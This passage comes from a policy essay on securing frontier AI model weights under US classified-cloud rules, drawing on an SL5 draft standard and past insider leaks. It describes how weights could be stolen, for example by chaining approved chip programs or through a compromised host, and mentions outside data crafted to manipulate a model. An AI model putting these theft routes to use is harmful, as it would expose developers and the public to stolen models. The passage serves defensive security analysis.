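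A limit on outgoing traffic would be among the easiest of the draft's additions to bring into an IL6 cloud. A mission owner can already put extra controls in its contract, and the limit does not require new kinds of AI chips. Someone would still have to separate the servers that hold the weights from everything else that needs a fast connection.

### Protecting weights inside the chip

AI chips normally work under the control of an ordinary computer, called the host, which loads programs onto them and moves data in and out. An attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the chips' memory. The SL5 draft tries to protect the weights even then by having each chip enforce its own security.

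The chip first starts up with software that its manufacturer has signed, and it records what it loaded. It then uses a key that the manufacturer built in to prove its identity and settings to whoever is sending the weights. The weights arrive encrypted. Before decrypting them, the chip blocks the host from the part of the chip's memory that will hold them. It runs only signed programs, encrypts whatever it sends to other chips, and encrypts its results before giving the host access again.

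Even approved programs can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one harmless program moves a block of numbers into a results area, and another sends out whatever is in that area. A compromised host could run them in turn repeatedly until it had collected the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could accept programs only in an approved order, or that developers could merge many small steps into larger programs and verify in advance that none of them leaks the weights.

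Commercial chips did not meet these requirements in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code. Chip makers also excluded physical attacks from their security guarantees. A state could use a technician in the server room, or someone who had recruited one, to carry out such an attack.

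Moving the chips into a more secure building reduces this risk but does not remove it. IL6 clouds run on much the same technology as commercial ones, so they probably share many weaknesses. The government cannot fix these quickly, because the fixes require new features that designers have to include before a chip goes into production. An attacker who tampers with the chip at the factory could get around all of these features, so the draft requires developers to test a sample of chips on delivery, for example by checking that the host cannot read protected memory. A sample may miss a few altered chips in a large shipment.

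Attacks can also arrive in outside data. The draft requires developers to hold all such data in a separate area and screen it for material meant to corrupt or manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening cannot reliably stop sophisticated attackers. The malware scans that staff run when they bring files into an IL6 cloud can also miss these attacks, because a document can manipulate a model without containing malicious code.

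### Where the government's rules are stronger

A private company cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as the government can. Under the SL5 draft, employees fill in a form modeled on the one for government clearances, but the company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. For people in the most sensitive jobs, it repeats the check every 13 months and interviews people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues still consider private vetting inherently limited and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, government information or a new law to do it well enough.

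Private companies also have less access to government technology. The NSA certifies encryption equipment that only the government and its contractors can use. The draft instead accepts commercially available devices with a lower certification, and requires two from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The draft still expresses uncertainty about whether such links can withstand a state attacker over long distances. The government also has technology for protecting chips from tampering, and according to Nevo, it has chosen not to share some of it.

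The biggest gap may be in accreditation. At IL6, DISA and DCSA check the independent assessor's report. At SL5, a developer's own security chief could certify that its building meets the rules, even while under pressure to get a new model trained. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

An IL6 cloud and an SL5 site would have different weak points. A spy might get a job more easily at the SL5 site, but would then find it harder to copy the weights. The vetting is better at IL6, but an administrator who passed it might be able to read a running model's memory. A developer with a classified contract could combine the two sets of rules, which would probably be stronger than either one.

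Copying the published IL6 rules would therefore leave important gaps against a standard state operation, and larger ones against a top-priority one. RAND's SL4 already includes hardware output limits, which IL6 lacks. Top-secret regions could be stronger, but outsiders cannot tell whether they limit outgoing data or give AI chips special protection. Most AI companies are probably further behind. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice at frontier AI organizations does not reach SL5. Adopting IL6 could be a real improvement for many AI companies, even though the first premise, as stated, is too strong.

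These comparisons cover only written requirements, and the SL5 draft has not yet been tested against an attack. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and the passwords of real employees. Commercial testers cannot fully imitate a state attacker. If such a government team repeatedly failed to steal the weights from an IL6 cloud, that would be much better evidence for the first premise than any list of controls.

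## How classified systems have held up against spies and insiders

The second premise of the template argument is that the government's controls work in practice. Most of the public evidence comes from the government's own networks, and some of it is more than fifteen years old. The table lists the best-known failures.

| Case | System | What left the system | Time before officials noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
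| Infection of US military networks, 2008 | Unclassified and classified military networks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | SIPRNet | About 750,000 documents | About four months |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | NSA networks | Up to about 1.5 million documents | About ten months |
| CIA hacking tools ("Vault 7"), 2016 | An accredited CIA development network | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Almost eleven months |
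| Jack Teixeira, 2022–2023 | JWICS | Text and photographs from classified documents | More than a year |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Unclassified cloud email | The key and, from the State Department alone, about 60,000 emails | About a month for the emails, unknown for the key |
| Digital escorts, about 2016–2025 | IL4 and IL5 cloud services | No publicly confirmed theft | Almost a decade |

None of these cases took place in a commercial IL6 or top-secret cloud. They are still relevant because those clouds rely on the same kinds of control, such as cleared staff, closed networks and accreditation.

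### Users who could read too much

Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had a legitimate SIPRNet account. She copied military reports and about 250,000 State Department cables onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents. Investigators identified her only after someone she had confided in online reported her.

Government rules require anyone who reads classified information to have both a clearance and a need to know. SIPRNet users had to have a clearance, but they mostly judged for themselves what they needed to know. This was partly deliberate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, agencies had put more of their files on shared networks so that analysts could connect information from different sources.

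Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit, which gave him access to JWICS. He posted classified material in a Discord chat group. According to Defense One (2023), the Air Force's inspector general found that many staff treated access to a system as permission to read whatever was on it. The inspector general also blamed Teixeira's superiors for failing to supervise him. MeriTalk reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the commander of Teixeira's wing.

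This kind of leak is easier to prevent with model weights than with documents. Thousands of analysts need to read intelligence reports, but a person who uses a chat assistant never needs to open the model file. If the host sets the permissions properly, an analyst in Manning's position could not copy the weights, but someone who maintains the servers, as Teixeira did for his unit, might be able to.

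### Administrators

Snowden had worked as a system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, employed by its contractors. He began copying files in mid-2012, according to a 2016 report by the House intelligence committee, and gave some of them to journalists the next year. The committee believed he took 1.5 million documents in all, but it is unclear how many he passed on.

Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole hacking tools he had helped build for the agency. In April 2016 he restored administrator privileges that he had lost in a transfer. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered his privileges removed, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. But he had already opened another administrator session, which he used to copy the unit's archives from the backups. He then deleted hundreds of log files. The CIA learned of the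 theft in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files as Vault 7.

The network Schulte stole from was accredited and met all the CIA's requirements at the time, according to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). But staff shared administrator passwords, nobody monitored what users did, and the unit had no effective controls on removable storage. The CIA monitored its main office network but let the units that ran specialized systems decide how, or whether, to police themselves. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by securing its office laptops and leaving researchers to secure its training servers.

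The CIA's estimate of its loss ranges from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes because the network kept too few records. Frontier models take up terabytes, so the low estimate is less than one model, while the high one could be several. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks had not obtained a folder of finished tools several terabytes in size, partly because a folder that large was harder to export. The folder was also better protected than the rest, so the case does not show how much size alone helped.

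Size is less of an obstacle for someone who can attach a drive. At 100 megabytes per second, copying 180 gigabytes takes half an hour and copying a terabyte takes almost three hours. In 2016 prosecutors said they had seized about 50 terabytes of data from Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking material home for about twenty years, although they did not say that all of it was classified.

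A weights file is probably most exposed to this kind of failure. Its protection depends on how many people have administrator privileges and whether anyone checks what they do. As an illustration, if each administrator had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft over five years would be about 2.5 percent with 50 administrators and about 0.25 percent with five. A foreign intelligence service would raise these odds by looking for the administrators who are easiest to recruit.

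### Malware on isolated networks

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread to both unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the infection two years later. He attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency and called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time.

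The malware needed instructions from computers on the internet, which it could not easily reach from a closed network. Its attempts to reach them helped the NSA discover it. Cleaning the networks took about 14 months. Public accounts don't establish whether the attackers got any classified files out.

An isolated network is better at stopping data from leaving than at keeping malware out. Malware designed to steal a model's weights from a classified cloud would need a way to get them out, such as the flash drives that carried it in. Moving a terabyte 8 gigabytes at a time would take 125 trips, and a careful host would probably notice.

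The Defense Department banned flash drives in November 2008 and relaxed the ban in early 2010. By then Manning was already copying files onto discs.

### A stolen key at a cloud provider

In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained one of the keys Microsoft used to sign the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. This let them forge tokens and open other people's mailboxes. Their victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, as ProPublica noted in a later investigation.

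The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and outside experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years before. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the hackers use it on government email. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes.

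Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key. The company first suggested that they had found it in a file saved when a system crashed, but later said it had found no crash file containing the key. A theft can be hard to trace even for a company with Microsoft's resources. Crash files could also expose a model's weights in the same way.

This email service was subject to FedRAMP rules, which are less strict than those for IL6. An IL6 provider must also run its cloud from separate management systems, so a key stolen from the commercial service should not work on the IL6 cloud. But the same company designs both clouds, and some of its practices may carry over.

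Accreditation does not always catch weaknesses like these. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* describes FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive but unclassified government data. FedRAMP asked in 2020 for detailed diagrams of how the service encrypted data. In late 2024 its reviewers had not found a breach, but they still lacked confidence in the service's security because Microsoft had not documented it properly. FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, with a warning to agencies considering it.

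### Engineers in China and their digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for almost a decade. The systems were at IL4 and IL5, so they held no classified information, but some of the data directly supported military operations. DISA's rules barred foreign persons from accessing such data. Microsoft worked around this by having US citizens with security clearances, called digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands.

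An engineer in China would take on a support request and meet an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the task, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's cloud. According to an escort at the staffing company Insight Global, its team of about 50 handled hundreds of these exchanges every month. The company advertised the escort job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only desirable.

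Many escorts could not tell what the commands would do. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would not know if a script labeled as a server repair did something malicious. He also said such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems. NIST guidance for maintenance work inside government offices already required escorts to be technically qualified.

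Cost seems to have been the main reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with federal officials for Microsoft, said the officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. Microsoft thought this would make the service far too expensive. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy reported opposing the escort plan as too risky, and said Crowley and a vice president had dismissed the concern. Crowley did not recall the discussion.

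Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it trained the escorts to protect sensitive data. It also had an employee in the United States review requests and used automated checks on new code. It maintained that it had told the government about the escorts.

ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. Microsoft wrote in the plan that screened operators escort "non-screened personnel", but did not mention China or foreign engineers. DISA accepted the plan. Microsoft paid another company, Kratos, to carry out the annual independent assessments. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that being paid by the companies it assesses influences its findings.

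DISA had also received a warning in 2024, when Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people, closed the case that August and referred the matter to DISA's managers. A year later, a DISA spokesman told ProPublica that "literally no one" seemed to know anything about the escorts. He had asked more than three dozen colleagues, according to ProPublica's podcast about the investigation. DISA then found the passage in Microsoft's plan and confirmed that it allowed escorts in some unclassified environments.

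Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds within days of the first article. ProPublica reported soon afterwards that Microsoft had used a similar system in a cloud for civilian agencies such as the Justice Department. In August, Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit of the program and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had harmed the department's systems. According to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, he said that Microsoft had designed the program to comply with contracting rules, but that it had exposed the department to unacceptable risk. ProPublica explained that a letter of concern is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead the government to end a contract.

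ProPublica reported that the September 2025 rules ban staff in China and require logs that record each command and identify the escort, the foreign worker and the worker's country. The rules were looser than Hegseth had demanded in July, when he wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems.

Congress added a ban to the defense policy law that President Trump signed in December. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis for contractors, says the ban covers citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, even when a US citizen supervises the work. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) instead says it covers people physically located in certain countries. The difference matters for, say, a Chinese citizen living in the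 United States as a permanent resident, whom DISA's earlier rules allowed to work at IL5.

It is still unclear whether anyone misused the escort system. The department told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The law required a briefing to congressional committees by June 1, 2026, and annual briefings after that on security incidents and how well the controls work, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. Microsoft does not seem to have lost much business. In May 2026 the department announced a five-year, $9.7 billion agreement to buy Microsoft software through Dell, according to the Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

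If a server maintained this way had held a model's weights, an escort could have pasted in a command that copied them or removed a limit on outgoing data. Someone might have found this in the logs later. The Insight Global escort was sure someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but not that it would be in time. Catching a theft late helps much less with weights than with most systems, because the developer cannot get stolen weights back.

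At IL6, administrators must be US citizens working from a dedicated Secret network, so the same arrangement would clearly break the rules. But the IL5 rules also appeared to exclude foreign engineers, and DISA approved a plan that allowed them. A developer that adopted the government's rules would need someone to check who actually administers the system, as well as what the security plan says.

### Reforms after the leaks

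The government tightened its controls after each major leak, with mixed results. After Manning's leak, the Defense Department disabled copying to removable storage on SIPRNet computers, except for about 12 percent that it said needed the function. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies that handle classified information to set up programs to detect insider threats. Standards issued in 2012, about when Snowden began copying files, required those agencies to monitor users on classified networks.

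After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA required two people for some of the work administrators had done alone. The Defense Department's inspector general audited seven of the NSA's reforms and reported in 2016 that the agency had only partly carried them out. The NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with special privileges or the number allowed to transfer data, and it had not extended the stricter login controls to all high-risk users.

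The CIA still had no user monitoring on its tool development network in 2016, more than four years after Obama's order. A CIA task force admitted that the agency had "moved too slowly" to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere. The task force also recommended separating the most sensitive tools from one another and strictly limiting who could see each one. When the task force's report became public in 2020, a CIA spokesman declined to discuss it and said only that the agency works to adopt the best available technology, SecurityWeek reported.

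Monitoring has helped investigators find leakers faster. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a classified report to a news website. The NSA learned of the leak when a journalist from the website contacted the government, not from its own monitoring. The agency's records then showed that six people had printed the report, and the FBI arrested Winner within days. A quick arrest can prevent a leaker from disclosing more documents, but it would protect a model's weights only if it came before the thief passed on the copy.

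After Teixeira's arrest, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered tighter control of Top Secret material, systems to detect electronic devices in SCIFs, and a new office to oversee insider-threat monitoring. The department has published little about how well these measures have worked.

### What the public record leaves out

The public record probably makes the government's controls look worse than they are in one respect. Agencies seldom announce that a safeguard stopped a spy, because doing so would help other spies. About 4 million people have been eligible for access to classified information in recent years, and very few of them are known to have stolen it in bulk. The government does sometimes publicize an arrest, as it did in 2022 when the FBI caught Jareh Dalke trying to sell secrets to an undercover agent he thought was Russian. Dalke had worked at the NSA for less than a month.

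The record also leaves out undetected failures. Manning, Snowden and Schulte gave their files to people who published them, and Teixeira's posts spread until journalists noticed. A spy who works for a foreign government has no reason to publish what they steal. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The CIA's task force wrote that if a foreign state had received the Vault 7 files and kept quiet, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of most data on the agency's specialized systems.

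Even when an agency investigates a failure, its findings may stay secret for years. The public can read parts of the CIA's report because Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after the report became evidence in a court case about the stolen tools, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on the stolen Microsoft key, but the Trump administration has since disbanded the board.

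Providers report IL6 incidents to the government through secure channels, so a breach of one of these clouds could easily remain secret. A lack of known breaches would therefore be only weak evidence that the clouds are secure. Commercial classified clouds are also fairly new and have held frontier models only since 2024, so a state attacker may not yet have made a serious attempt to steal model weights from one.

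These cases give the second premise limited support. Closed networks and restricted access seem to make bulk theft by outsiders difficult, since none of the large thefts from classified networks in the table came from someone breaking in over the internet. The controls have been much less reliable against insiders with special privileges. Several agencies had also accredited systems or approved plans without checking that the protections worked, so an AI company could meet the same written rules and still be easy to steal from.

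## Can training and research run under classified rules?

The third premise of the template argument is that developers can apply the government's controls where they train and use their models. Classified clouds provide little direct evidence for this, because the models are trained before they are installed there. The host installs fixed weights, gives cleared staff access to the model, and changes little until the next version.

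A developer's own data centers are much busier. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes clusters of tens of thousands of AI chips where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. One failed machine can halt a training run that takes weeks. Developers therefore save the partly trained model often so they can restart from the latest saved version, called a checkpoint. They must guard every checkpoint because each one is another copy of the weights.

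| | Hosting a finished model | Training and research |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed until the next version | Change throughout training, with frequent checkpoints |
| Software | Occasional approved releases | New code every day |
| Outside data | Users' questions and documents | A large and continuing supply from the internet and other sources |
| Staff | Cleared administrators | Researchers and engineers, many of them from abroad |
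| Location | Each region can run a complete copy | Several sites may work on one model |
| Users | Cleared government staff and contractors | The developer's staff and often the public |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centers that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate much value in one place. They face the same threats from state attackers and insiders as a classified cloud, but the work inside them is harder to restrict.

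### Clearances and foreign staff

At IL6, administrators must be US citizens, and those with access to customer data need a clearance. An employee can normally get a clearance only if their employer has a government contract that requires access to classified information. Commercial AI research involves no such contract, and the weights on a developer's own servers are not normally classified, so the government has no reason to clear the people who work on them.

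A developer that also sells to the government can avoid part of this problem. Anthropic, for example, has a Top Secret facility clearance. But a classified contract supports clearances only for the staff who work on it, not for a whole research department.

The citizenship rule is a bigger obstacle. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the rule would exclude a smaller share. Figures for individual companies are not public.

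A nationality rule can stop work abruptly, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

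Just Security recommends vetting employees according to what they can access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Anyone who works with unreleased models would undergo a review of their ties to certain countries, and the few who can move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. Defense contractors and chipmakers have used similar plans for decades to employ foreign staff around export-controlled technology. Chinese nationals would remain a hard case because US policy under the arms export rules is to deny licenses for them. A developer might have to keep them away from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model.

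The SL5 draft replaces clearances with five private vetting tiers. The obligations grow with each employee's access:

- Tiers 1 and 2 require a standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring.
- Tier 3 adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs.
- Tier 4 adds notice of travel and interviews with the employee and their references.
- Tier 5, for people who look after the weights, adds restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

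Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

The draft's rules for buildings could cancel much of the benefit of these tiers. All hardware and terminals on the protected network must be in restricted rooms, and only tier 5 employees may enter those rooms without an escort. A researcher who only needs the less sensitive part of the network would have to qualify for the top tier or have an escort all day. If 500 researchers needed escorts and each escort could watch five of them, the company would need 100 escorts. A later version will probably have to relax one of these rules.

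State law also limits how a private employer can vet candidates. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, it must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

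The main weakness of private vetting is that the company cannot see government records. An agency could check those records, keep the sensitive findings, and send the company only a recommendation about access. This is probably the best available substitute for giving every researcher a clearance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists help with personnel vetting among the services that agencies may offer to willing AI companies.

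### SCIF construction for a large data center

A SCIF is often a suite of offices or a server room. A data center for training frontier models is far larger, and its cooling pipes, power lines and data cables all have to pass through the secure perimeter. A site that draws one gigawatt might hold roughly 7,000 racks, assuming about 130 kilowatts per rack and some power for cooling. If all the racks processed protected weights, the SL5 draft would require a shielded enclosure for each.

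Offices would have to change too. The draft allows protected rooms in places such as San Francisco but bans wireless devices, microphones, cameras and video calls inside them, so a researcher would have to leave the room to phone a colleague.

No public estimate seems to exist for the cost of building a whole training site to SCIF standards. Amazon's plan for nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity suggests that large secure AI facilities are feasible, but Amazon has not said how much of that capacity will be in SCIFs.

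A developer could reduce the cost by shielding only the systems that hold the most valuable weights. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether those systems need a separate rack, room or building, or whether weaker shielding would be enough. They also suggest that the government's SCIF rules may need an update and special additions for AI data centers.

The developer would still need someone to approve the result. The government accredits SCIFs for its own compartmented information, so a company that stores only commercial weights has no government accreditor. An outside auditor would be more credible than the self-certification in the SL5 draft, especially if the developer could not overrule the findings. The experts who advised Gekker and colleagues ranked assessment and auditing protocols for AI companies seventh among their security priorities. Such protocols could stop a developer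 from certifying itself, though the auditor would still lack the government's knowledge of foreign spies.

### New code and outside data

Frontier models have taken a long time to reach government users. Microsoft spent 18 months putting GPT-4 into a top-secret cloud, and almost nine months passed between the announcement of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil and its release there. These delays include engineering, testing and approvals, so they don't measure how long it takes to bring a file into a closed network. They still indicate a pace too slow for researchers who change their code several times a day.

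A developer can avoid much of the delay by writing the code inside the closed network. Under the SL5 draft, researchers can try out unreviewed programs on the outer network, and only programs that enter the weight enclaves need testing and signing. Software and data from outside still have to go through an import process, but edits made inside the network do not.

The restrictions most affect people who need direct access to the weights, such as engineers who keep a training run going and scientists who study a model's internal workings. If a software fault stops a run on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and the engineers wait six hours for someone to test and sign the repair, the idle chips cost $1.2 million. A developer could prepare signed diagnostic tools in advance, but they would not cover every fault.

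The outer network also offers less protection, although it holds much of the research and software behind a model. Adding more barriers there would slow research further.

Training data creates a similar conflict between speed and safety. Under the draft, automated tools screen incoming data, and staff then review all or a sample of the flagged material. Developers could prepare a large collection of text this way weeks before a training run. The process works less well for models that learn by using live websites or other online services, which the closed network cannot reach. The developer would have to build copies of those services inside the network.

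Congress has also shown interest in getting models into government use faster. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill includes a section called "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". A faster path for finished models would help government users but would not help a developer with its daily code changes.

### Training at more than one site

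Some developers may want to train one model across several data centers, for example because no single site has enough electricity. The SL5 draft makes this very difficult because each weight enclave has to fit inside one facility and direct network connections between enclaves are prohibited. Large transfers between enclaves therefore have to travel on encrypted drives.

During training, each group of chips computes small corrections to the model's weights, called a gradient. The groups then combine their gradients so that they all continue with the same model. A gradient has about one number per weight, so for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per number, it is about 2 terabytes. Sending it once at 100 megabits per second would take almost two days.

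Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange gradients once a day by carrying them to each other on drives. If a training step takes 20 seconds, each site would complete 4,320 steps between exchanges, and the copies of the model could drift far apart. Researchers have developed methods that let sites exchange results less often, but a daily exchange would be a large change from normal practice.

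The simpler solution is to train each protected model at one site and use other sites for separate work. Developers could still move finished models on physical drives, since they would need to do so only occasionally. Training at a single site would favor companies that can find enough land and power in one place. If encrypted links prove safe over long distances, which the draft leaves open, the rule against connecting enclaves might be stricter than necessary.

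### Public customers

Serving public customers is least compatible with the draft, which bans publicly accessible systems from the protected network. A developer could not run its consumer chatbot there, even with a strict limit on outgoing data.

The draft's main use case is a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company could keep that model in the enclave and offer the public an older or smaller one from an ordinary data center. This protects less if the public model is only slightly weaker, because a spy can steal that one and gain nearly as much.

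A developer could also keep the weights in an enclave and connect it to the outside through a narrow gateway. Guo and Tomlinson describe gateways that filter and log requests, and note that some high-security AI data centers can limit how fast data enters and leaves. The gateway would make the weights harder to copy, but anyone with an account could still send hostile prompts or collect answers to train an imitation. This compromise is weaker than the SL5 draft, but it would improve security for a developer that now serves the public from the same network its researchers use.

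### Switching on within six months

The task force expects developers to adopt these restrictions in stages. A developer would make the slow preparations years ahead while working normally. Within six months of deciding to switch, it would move its most valuable models into the enclaves and cut their outside connections.

This plan postpones most of the lost productivity until a model is valuable enough to justify it. But a spy who copies the weights before the switch keeps them, and an employee already recruited by a foreign service might pass the vetting and move into the enclave. The developer also has to recognize at least six months ahead that it will need the protection. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a special effort, AI research will likely reach its thresholds for automation before anyone achieves SL5.

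A pilot could show how much the restrictions slow training and research. The task force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a listing for a research training program. If the companies ran real training jobs there and published the delays, developers would have much better evidence than the examples above.

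### US policy since July 2025

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, includes an item on building high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes its requirement that they "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Breaking Defense reported that the plan put the Defense Department in charge of an interagency effort to write new technical standards for these centers. The item concerns the government's own use of AI, so it does not commit anyone to protecting a company's commercial research.

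Data center security may also have received less attention than other parts of the plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, summarized the plan for Congress in January 2026 as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

Congress went further in the defense policy law of December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make its contractors follow it. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". The law covers model weights, source code and training data, and it applies to development as well as hosting. It could therefore apply to the copy of a model that a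 developer keeps on its own servers, which DISA's cloud rules do not cover.

The law applies only to companies whose agreements with the department involve developing, deploying, storing or hosting AI. A developer that works with the department through an integrator might not be covered unless the department extends the rules to subcontractors. The department must also weigh the rules' security benefits against how much they would slow AI development, so it could decide that some SCIF-style restrictions would slow research too much.

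Lawmakers set no deadline for the framework, and it is unclear whether the department has finished it. They required only a status update within 180 days, or by June 16, 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) separately calls for a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report on threats and security measures by August 31, 2026.

Civilian standards are also at an early stage. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the agency's standards work as a response to the Action Plan and announces a workshop for July 22 and 23, 2026. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI unit. A few days later NIST released the draft by Guo and Tomlinson and invited comments until September 25. The draft analyzes threats and makes basic, voluntary recommendations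 for private companies. It leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related effort, although the government's classified rules have most to offer on buildings and staff.

NSPM-11, which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, gave officials 90 days to write a plan for advanced computing that should include high-security AI facilities. It gave agencies 120 days to form security partnerships with willing companies. Besides vetting, the partnerships could include threat intelligence, simulated attacks and better protection for data centers. The deadlines fell in early September and early October, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The facilities also depend on funding from Congress.

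Public money could matter more than another standard, because a developer bears all the harm from slower research, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Nevo proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. Both recommendations come from people with a professional interest in AI security, but the point about incentives is sound.

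### Who would control the models

Classified rules would also give the government more power over AI developers. Officials could decide who may enter a laboratory, which buildings may open and which new systems may run. They could delay an approval for reasons unrelated to security, and the developer might be unable to explain the dispute publicly.

This concern has a precedent in the conflict between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Nick Patience, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, said the conflict proved that the government can still sanction a vendor whose ethics clash with national security demands. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or significantly change it without federal approval. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A developer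 whose research sites depended on government accreditation would risk losing the use of those sites as well as its contracts.

Classifying a developer's research would also reduce outside scrutiny. An employee who told a journalist about a dangerous experiment could face prosecution instead of a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, and independent researchers would have trouble checking the company's claims. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, already accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in the memorandum.

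Supporters of strong security can reply that theft also gives power to a government. A rival state that stole a model could use it for surveillance or cyberattacks without answering to American courts, legislators or voters. With weak security, a government would still get the model, and the most capable spies would determine which one.

How these risks compare depends partly on how far ahead the stolen model is and how well courts and Congress restrain the government at home. But the objection applies mainly to classifying the research and to government ownership of the data centers, as in Nevo's proposal. A company can shield its servers, limit outgoing data and require two people to approve a copy without giving officials power over its research. Private security also has a political drawback, because it leaves a powerful model under the control of a few executives and employees. A developer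 could reduce the loss of scrutiny by letting outsiders test the model through a monitored connection, without access to the weights.

### Which controls transfer

The third premise is true of many individual controls but not of the government's rules as a whole. The table applies those rules to a developer that trains models at its own sites and also serves the public.

| Control | Fit | What would change |
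|---|---|---|
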